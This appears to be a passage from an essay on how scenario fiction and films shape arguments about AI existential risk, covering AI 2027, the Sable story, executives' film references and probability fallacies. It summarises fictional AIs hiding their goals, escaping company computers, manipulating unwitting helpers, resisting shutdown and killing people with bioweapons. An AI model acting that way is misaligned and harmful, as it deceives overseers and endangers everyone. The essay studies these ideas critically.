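Some people who worry about AI write scenario fiction, which means detailed, invented stories of the future that support an argument or forecast. The best-known example about AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, had left OpenAI the year before. One of his four co-authors was Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex.

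According to the scenario's website, the team first made separate forecasts of computing power, when AI would match the best programmers, how much that would speed up research, what goals the systems would have, and how well companies would protect the systems from theft. They then wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would follow from the events so far. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and received comments from more than 100 readers. Alexander rewrote the result to make it more enjoyable to read.

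In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival and uses each AI system to help build the next. By March 2027, its system Agent-3 is as good as the best human programmers. In the autumn, researchers find signs that its successor, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee must decide whether to continue. In one ending it continues, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. In the other, which the team wrote afterwards, the company returns to systems it can monitor, and a small group of people gains enormous power.

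I. J. Good did not say how quickly intelligent machines would improve one another. *AI 2027* puts numbers on it. Agent-3 makes research about four times as fast, and Agent-4 about 50 times as fast. Suppose some body of research would take people four years without AI:

4 years ÷ 4 = 1 year (Agent-3)

4 years ÷ 50 ≈ 29 days (Agent-4)

The whole timetable depends on these multipliers. Someone who thinks progress depends mostly on slow experiments and scarce chips, and less on the supply of researchers, would choose much smaller multipliers, and events that take a few months in the timetable would take years.

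*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, so it gives each event a date instead of spreading the probability over many years. When it came out, Kokotajlo thought AGI was as likely to arrive after 2028 as before it, and his co-authors expected it later than he did. Many readers nevertheless took the title as a firm prediction. By September 2025, when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for a podcast that introduced the scenario as a "narrative forecast", he was arguing that AGI could arrive by 2029.

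Journalists introduced the *AI 2027* scenario by referring to the much older *Terminator* films. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) began his conversation with Kokotajlo by asking when Skynet would be fully operational. He also used the films to explain the scenario's bad ending in his newsletter piece *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (2025). However, the AI in *AI 2027* does not hate people and has no resistance to fight.

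### Who read it, and what they thought

In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) noted that the AI 2027 scenario had attracted a lot of attention less than two weeks after its publication. JD Vance, the American vice-president, made the clearest public statement by a senior politician when he told Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he had read the paper by Douthat's recent guest, meaning Kokotajlo. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #117*, took this as encouragement to write essays, since someone like Vance might read them.

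When Douthat asked whether the government might have to slow AI down, Vance said he didn't know, because if the United States paused, China might not. Two months later the administration published an AI plan whose title began "Winning the Race". Vance may have taken the scenario seriously without changing his mind about policy. He may also have read it as a reason not to fall behind, much as Work used *The Terminator*.

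Critics objected to the forecasts and to their presentation as a story. Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to rest on scientific evidence. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a more detailed criticism. He examined the code behind the forecast of when superhuman AI programmers would arrive and found that one version assumed a curve that rises to infinity within a few years, almost regardless of how capable AI is today. He feared that readers would find the story more credible because the modelling behind it seemed rigorous. The team accepted some of his points and revised the model.

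Kokotajlo and his colleagues admit that predicting such events is close to impossible. They compare their work to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script. They say writing out the whole sequence made them notice questions they had missed, and that definite predictions let others check later who was right. Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario for similar reasons, while warning that nobody can see the future.

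Definite predictions have an advantage over a film like *The Matrix* because people can check whether they come true on time. But the predictions that people can check soonest are about computing power and programming, while the most important claim is that the resulting system would turn against its makers. A team could be right about computing power and programming and still be wrong about that claim.

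### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Most of the book is argument, but the middle part is a story about an AI called Sable, built by a company called Galvanic.

Galvanic leaves Sable to work on hard mathematical problems overnight. Sable finds that it wants things its makers did not intend, and hides this from them. Later it copies itself out of the company's computers, acquires money, and finds people to work for it, some of whom do not know they are helping an AI. It then releases a virus that gives people cancer. Governments and companies give AI more and more computers and laboratories to find treatments, until Sable no longer needs people.

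This is the kind of detailed account that Andrew Ng had asked for in 2023. However, Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to happen this way. They say they can predict the ending but not the route, just as someone playing a much stronger chess player can predict losing but not the moves. The story only illustrates their argument, so how plausible a reader finds the virus neither supports nor refutes the argument. Even so, a detailed story often feels more probable than a vague one. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, thought the argument depended on AI making a sudden leap in ability and that the book did too little to show such a leap was likely.

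### Stories that company heads cite

The heads of AI companies refer to fiction too, often with approval.

| Who | Where and when | Story | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | CNBC interview, June 2014 | *The Terminator* | Warning |
| Elon Musk | Conversation with Rishi Sunak, November 2023 | Iain M. Banks's Culture novels | Hope |
| Sam Altman | Blog post "Machine intelligence, part 1", February 2015 | Evil AI in science fiction generally | Contrast with the real danger |
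| Sam Altman | Post on X, May 2024 | *Her* | Hope |
| Dario Amodei | Essay "Machines of Loving Grace", October 2024 | A poem by Richard Brautigan and Banks's *The Player of Games* | Hope |
| Dario Amodei | Essay "The Adolescence of Technology", January 2026 | *Contact* | Warning |

Altman's 2015 post is the most relevant to the claim about fiction. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that it need not be "the inherently evil sci-fi version" to kill everyone. It might just not care about people while pursuing some other goal. That is Nick Bostrom's argument, and Altman recommended Bostrom's book in the post.

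In May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, Altman posted the word "her". In the film *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with an AI voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Johansson then disclosed that Altman had asked her the previous September to be the voice of ChatGPT, and that she had refused. OpenAI withdrew the voice it had used, but denied that it was meant to sound like hers. This is better evidence of a film influencing a decision than the Biden case, because the offer was specific and came before the product. But the film seems to have affected how the product sounded without making anyone at the company more afraid of it.

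In his first essay, Amodei warns against "sci-fi baggage". He thinks talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes people take claims about AI less seriously, though he ends the essay by discussing a novel about a galactic civilisation. His second essay begins with a scene from *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. AI models learn from text that includes many stories in which machines rebel, and Amodei thinks those stories could also affect how a model expects itself to behave.

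Musk and Amodei both find hope in Banks's Culture novels, which depict a society of great comfort run by benevolent machines called Minds. People in the Culture do as they please, but the Minds make nearly all the important decisions. The novels could also support fear, because some readers would call this society an existential catastrophe, however pleasant, if people could never regain control of those decisions.

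### Would the decisions have been different?

A recorded case can show that someone had encountered a story before making a decision, and occasionally that the story prompted a particular question, as *WarGames* did. Showing that the decision would have been different without the story would require a comparison, such as a draft written before the screening. The July 2023 fact sheet comes close to providing one for Biden, and it suggests that he would have signed an order anyway. No comparable record has been found for Reagan's directive.

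Other governments, which offer a rougher comparison, were regulating AI without the influence of a Tom Cruise film. Boak and O'Brien point out that when Biden signed his order, the European Union had been working on its own AI rules for more than two years and China had already adopted some.

Recorded cases are also unusual. Weinberg watched hundreds of films with Reagan and knew of only one that affected Reagan's thinking in office. Journalists have retold that story for decades and have had no reason to write about the other films, so a collection of such cases will make films look more influential than they usually are.

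## Whether background or origin counts against a warning

Even if everyone who fears AI were an outsider who got the idea from a film, sceptics would still need an argument that this justifies ignoring the warning. Two such arguments are common, though people seldom write out the premises.

### "They don't build AI"

The argument from background runs as follows:

1. The people who warn of existential risk from AI do not build AI systems.
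2. People who do not build AI systems lack the knowledge to judge whether future systems will be dangerous.
3. A warning deserves little weight if the people who give it lack the relevant knowledge.
4. The warning about AI therefore deserves little weight.

The first premise is false, since Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many signers of "Pacing the Frontier" have built AI systems. Changing it to "most of the people who warn" would not help much. So few people build AI that outsiders are most of the people who hold almost any opinion about it, including that it is safe.

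The second premise holds for some questions better than others. Someone who trains language models knows how they learn, how they fail and how hard it is to change their behaviour. This knowledge helps in judging whether a larger system might pick up goals its makers did not intend. It helps much less in judging how fast the technology will advance, or whether a company would switch off a profitable system in time. Herbert Simon, who knew as much about AI as anyone at the time, predicted a computer chess champion thirty years too early.

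Experts have also been too dismissive. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked to atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a physicist who had done no nuclear research, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of the chain reaction, which makes atomic bombs possible. But the story is famous because it is unusual, and people rarely remember the many times an expert rightly dismissed an amateur's idea.

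Rodney Brooks has a better reason for trusting people who know present systems. He expects machines to become dangerous gradually, so that people will deal with "quite annoying machines" and then belligerent ones long before any that could threaten humanity. Schneier (2023) quotes this with approval in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. Schneier, a security expert, had just signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and he ended by telling himself not to sign any more group statements. He still thought catastrophic risk was worth worrying about, because AI systems and robots increasingly act on the physical world and an attacker who finds one flaw can often use it against every machine of the same type.

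Brooks's argument depends on people being able to predict how stronger machines will behave from how weaker ones do. Nick Bostrom fears that a system might behave well only while it is weak, which would leave people little warning. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is arguably one of the early, milder cases Brooks had in mind, but it does not show how long people will have before a serious one.

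The third premise is reasonable when people have only the warning itself to judge. A famous physicist's fame should not count for much if he says that AI could end humanity and gives no reasons. Once he gives reasons, other people can check them, and it no longer matters much who he is. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is just as strong when a novelist repeats it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's rule in *The Genetic Fallacy* is that technical arguments, if there are any, take priority over theories about people's motives.

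*Red teaming existential risk from AI* complains that the debate seems to depend on how many experts believe in the risk. It calls this a poor substitute for evidence, since experts are subject to the same biases as everyone else. The complaint is aimed at people who worry about the risk, but it applies equally to a headline announcing that AI researchers "know better" than Bill Gates.

### Specialists who choose their own subject

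Another reply is that the second premise relies on the wrong kind of expertise. Companies pay outsiders to try to break into their networks, because the people who wrote the software are often bad at imagining how someone might misuse it. AI safety researchers see themselves in a similar role. On this view, someone who studies how control over AI systems fails can judge the danger better than someone who makes the systems faster.

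The usual answer is that safety researchers selected themselves. The philosophy of religion is a well-known example of the same problem. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, about 72% of specialists in that field accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. Few atheists find this troubling, because believers are more likely to take up the subject. Some specialists may have found the arguments persuasive once they studied them, but the survey doesn't show how many.

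Unlike philosophers of religion, AI safety researchers can run experiments that might prove them wrong. A test of whether a model resists being switched off can come out either way, and a sceptic can repeat it. It therefore makes sense to give their results more weight than their opinions. The opinions of people who build AI also deserve less weight, because those people chose their work too.

People who changed their minds after learning more, as Hinton and Bengio did, are more informative than people who have always held the same view. But a safety researcher who stops worrying may move to another field without telling anyone.

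### Who gains from which answer

Sceptics often add that the people who warn have something to gain. Some do, but so do people who offer reassurance.

| Group | What it could gain by calling the risk high | What it could gain by calling the risk low |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Products that seem powerful; rules that smaller rivals cannot afford | Less regulation and no pressure to pause |
| Chip suppliers | Very little | Customers who keep buying chips |
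| Safety organisations | Donations and influence | Easier relations with AI companies |
| Engineers at AI companies | A sense that their work is important | Salaries, valuable shares and a clear conscience |
| Researchers who study other harms | Very little | More money and attention for their own subject |

Andrew Ng has accused AI companies of using talk of extinction as publicity. Such talk can make a product sound impressive and an executive seem responsible. But it is an odd way to advertise, since a company could promote its model without suggesting that the model might kill people, and the warnings also invite regulation. Sam Altman published his 2015 warning ten months before he helped found OpenAI, so he was not advertising its products. He may still have found the idea useful later, when he needed to recruit researchers and raise money.

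Safety organisations depend on donors who think the danger is serious. A researcher there who decided that the risk was negligible might have to look for another job, and few people are entirely unaffected by that prospect. Engineers at AI companies have the opposite incentive, with more money at stake. Someone whose shares will be worth millions if the company keeps going has a strong motive to believe that it should, or that the danger is real but their own presence reduces it.

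A reader's comment on *The Genetic Fallacy* suggests heavily discounting any argument from a group that will make money if it persuades people, however good the evidence. The reader gives the example of a drug company whose scientists, without lying, work so hard to show that a pill does not cause one feared side effect that they never look for others. An AI company that tests its models thoroughly for the dangers it has already thought of could make the same mistake, and so could a safety group with a grant to look for deception. But following the reader's suggestion as a general rule would leave almost nobody to listen to, because every group in the table has some interest in the answer.

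Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her seat. Her motive does not show that her position is wrong. If the position had instead lost her donations, we might admire her courage, but that would not show that she was right. Likewise, Jacob Coxon's decision to give up his job at Anthropic does not show that he is right.

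A motive matters most when someone asks to be trusted. If a chip company's chief executive would call the danger imaginary whether it was or not, we learn almost nothing when he says it is. We would learn much more if he said the danger was real, or if a safety organisation reported that a model it had expected to be dangerous was safe. In 1941 C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the habit of explaining why people are wrong before showing that they are, and both sides do this when they talk about each other's money.

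### "It's like a film"

The second argument is shorter:

1. The claim that AI could destroy humanity resembles the plot of a film.
2. Film plots are invented.
3. The claim is therefore false.

Many true things resemble invented stories, so a warning's resemblance to one does not show that it is false. Jules Verne wrote about an ocean-crossing submarine decades before navies had one. In 1932, the year before he thought of the chain reaction, Szilard read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about a war with atomic bombs. He later said that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read the novel, and that this was why he did not want his patent to become public.

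Judging a belief by where it came from, when other evidence is available, is called the genetic fallacy. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of people who oppose smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. Smoking is harmful, and doctors would have found this out even if the Nazis had never existed. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but chemists accept it because of their experiments.

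A suspicious origin can leave a belief without support, but it rarely shows that the belief is false. Klement explains that it would show this only if the source were "anti-reliable", meaning wrong much more often than right. Most bad sources are only unreliable. For example, a magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time.

A film's plot includes hundreds of details, so as a prediction it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. We can safely ignore anyone who expects the future to match *The Terminator* in detail. But the general idea that machines might become more capable than people and take control involves far fewer guesses, and the film is not evidence for or against it.

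### When a story would have persuaded people anyway

A more careful sceptic would not claim that the warning is false. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, begins with a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet and then learns that it is a novel, whose author knew nothing about any such planet. The reader should stop believing the book, even though events like those it describes may by chance be happening somewhere. Applied to AI, the argument becomes:

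1. Many people believe that AI could destroy humanity because stories made the idea vivid.
2. The stories would have been just as vivid if the idea were false.
3. These people would therefore believe it whether or not it was true.
4. If people would believe something whether or not it was true, their belief is weak evidence for it.
5. Their belief is therefore weak evidence that AI could destroy humanity.

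This is a good argument as far as it goes, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and then learn that a friend is afraid of it. If films would have given your friend a 60% chance of being afraid in either case, the new probability is:

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 10%

You have learned nothing. But suppose your friend understands the subject well enough to have an 80% chance of being afraid if the danger is real and only a 40% chance if it is not. Then the probability rises:

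(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%

The argument applies only where its first premise, about what caused people's beliefs, is true. That premise may well describe someone who has seen the films and never heard a reason to worry. It poorly describes the researchers who accepted the technical argument when Vael Gates explained it to them, or Hinton, whose reason was that digital networks can share what they learn. Even when the argument succeeds, it does not show that a belief is inaccurate, as Korman points out.

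The same reasoning applies to disbelief. Someone who laughs at the warning because it reminds them of Skynet would laugh whether or not the danger was real, so their laughter isn't evidence that AI is safe.

In *The Genetic Fallacy*, however, Yudkowsky warns that once an idea is in someone's head, they tend to find support for it everywhere. He advises people to be very suspicious if they stop trusting a source but still believe what it taught them. A safety researcher who first feared machines because of a film and later found better reasons should therefore check those reasons with particular care.

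### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky had already written about films in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He writes that more than half the time, people responded to his introduction to advanced AI by mentioning *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They did not believe the films were true, but they would ask whether AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as they might have asked about an event in fourteenth-century Italy. The events in the film never happened, so it provides no historical record.

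Yudkowsky gives several reasons why even the future a careful novelist imagines is a bad forecast. One comes from Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than a war that human heroes win, but it would be dull to watch. Stories also cannot express uncertainty, because they have to choose one version of events. Yudkowsky's example is a hero who enters an alien spaceship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45%.

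Yudkowsky is most worried about what people leave out when they start from a film. If the first question is whether the future will be like *The Matrix*, people go on to discuss robot armies and who would win. Nobody asks how many different kinds of mind engineers might build, or how much depends on the way they build the first one. Yudkowsky admits he has made this mistake himself. When someone cited a weak character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about computers connected to the brain, he indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was defending a fictional person.

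The logical point is sound, but the essay offers less support for its claim about psychology. Yudkowsky argues that if a glimpse of a single word can change people's estimates, a two-hour film must do far more damage. Other researchers have since repeated several well-known experiments on that kind of influence and failed to reproduce the results. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter also found no overall effect when they reminded people of films about killer robots. Drezner cites research suggesting that people process fiction and nonfiction in broadly similar ways. This would support Yudkowsky's claim, but it does not show how large fiction's effect is.

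### Why detailed stories feel likely

In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. On average, the second group's estimates were more than three times as high, although the second outcome cannot happen without the first. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, and a story sounds more plausible when it includes a reason for what happens.

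Stories about AI have many steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will build machines more capable than people this century, a 50% chance that the machines will have goals people do not share, and a 50% chance that people will fail to stop them. If the steps are independent, the chance of all three is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

A reader who gives each step of a story even odds may finish it feeling that the ending has even odds too. Naming the company and describing the night the system escapes will probably make the story feel likelier still, though every added detail makes it less probable. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. It is fair to ask the same about *AI 2027* and the story of Sable in his own book.

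The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did the multiplication in a report he wrote in 2021. He divided the argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Critics say that dividing an argument into many steps lowers the estimate, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 80% would give a six-step argument a probability of at most 26% (0.8⁶), even if every step was almost certain.

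The steps may also depend on one another. If machines with unwanted goals would be good at avoiding control, the chance that people fail to stop them might be 80%, which would raise the answer in the first example from 12.5% to 20%. Each story also describes only one way for things to go wrong. If ten different stories each have a 2% chance of happening, and at most one of them can happen, the total chance of disaster is 20%. A sceptic could correctly judge each story far-fetched and still badly underestimate the total risk.

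Reassuring stories also depend on several steps. For example, engineers might notice the problem in time, find a fix, and persuade every company to adopt it. If each step independently has an 80% chance of happening, the chance of all three is about 51%. The conjunction fallacy is therefore as much a reason to distrust confident optimism as confident doom.

When people rate a detailed version of an event as more probable than the general one, either estimate could be wrong, as a reader's comment on *Conjunction Fallacy* points out. That also makes it hard to know which estimate to correct. A story may exaggerate a danger, or it may describe a route to it that people had overlooked. When researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey rated loss of control as more likely than catastrophe from any cause, the first estimate could have been too high or the second too low.

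In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found in six studies that spelling out the details of an event could make it seem less likely, especially when people already had those details in mind. The extra detail made the event harder to take in, and people treated that difficulty as a sign that it was improbable. Most people already know the usual story of a robot uprising, so another description might make them less worried.

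### Is Skynet such a bad comparison?

Most people who warn about AI reject any comparison with *The Terminator*. In a 2018 conversation with Sam Harris, Yudkowsky joked that everyone on every side was annoyed with journalists who put the robot's picture on their articles. In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger skluug argues that the comparison is much fairer than these objections suggest. skluug begins by claiming "zero relevant expertise". Anyone who has the film can check what it shows, so the author's background is not a reason to dismiss the argument.

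According to skluug, the case for worrying is that people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and that it may not share their goals. These ideas make a good plot for the same reason that they make a real concern. In the first two *Terminator* films, Skynet attacks people to protect itself, a motive that safety researchers expect from machines with many different goals. This weakens the usual objection that Skynet hates people, while the machine in the technical argument does not. One person who had often repeated that objection later admitted that he had not seen *Terminator 2* at the time.

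skluug readily gives up the time travel. As for the evenly matched war between people and machines, the essay argues that if a superintelligent machine would win easily, the honest thing to say is that the danger is "worse than Terminator". Communicators who deny the resemblance and then describe machines killing everyone are likely to confuse their audience. They also give up a chance to use a story that everybody knows. The philosopher Toby Ord credits the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to win support in the 1990s for the search for dangerous asteroids, although he doubts that the same approach would work for other risks.

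The essay goes further and suggests that stories about hostile AI are popular because AI might really turn on people. If so, the stories would partly reflect the facts, which would answer the second premise of the debunking argument. But zombie stories are popular too, even though nobody expects real zombies, because a story only needs a threat that audiences can imagine.

Readers raised better objections to the essay's advice. An engineer or official may give a speaker only a minute, and if the speaker begins with *The Terminator*, the listener may conclude that the worry came from a film. "AI risk" also covers biased software and mass surveillance, which are nothing like Skynet. And most of the film shows people fighting robots and surviving, so viewers remember the danger as physical robots.

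Those memories could lead people to the wrong precautions. Someone who took the film as a guide might ban robot soldiers and keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Both might be sensible, but neither would stop a system that had no body and worked through bank accounts, laboratories and people who did not know they were helping it.
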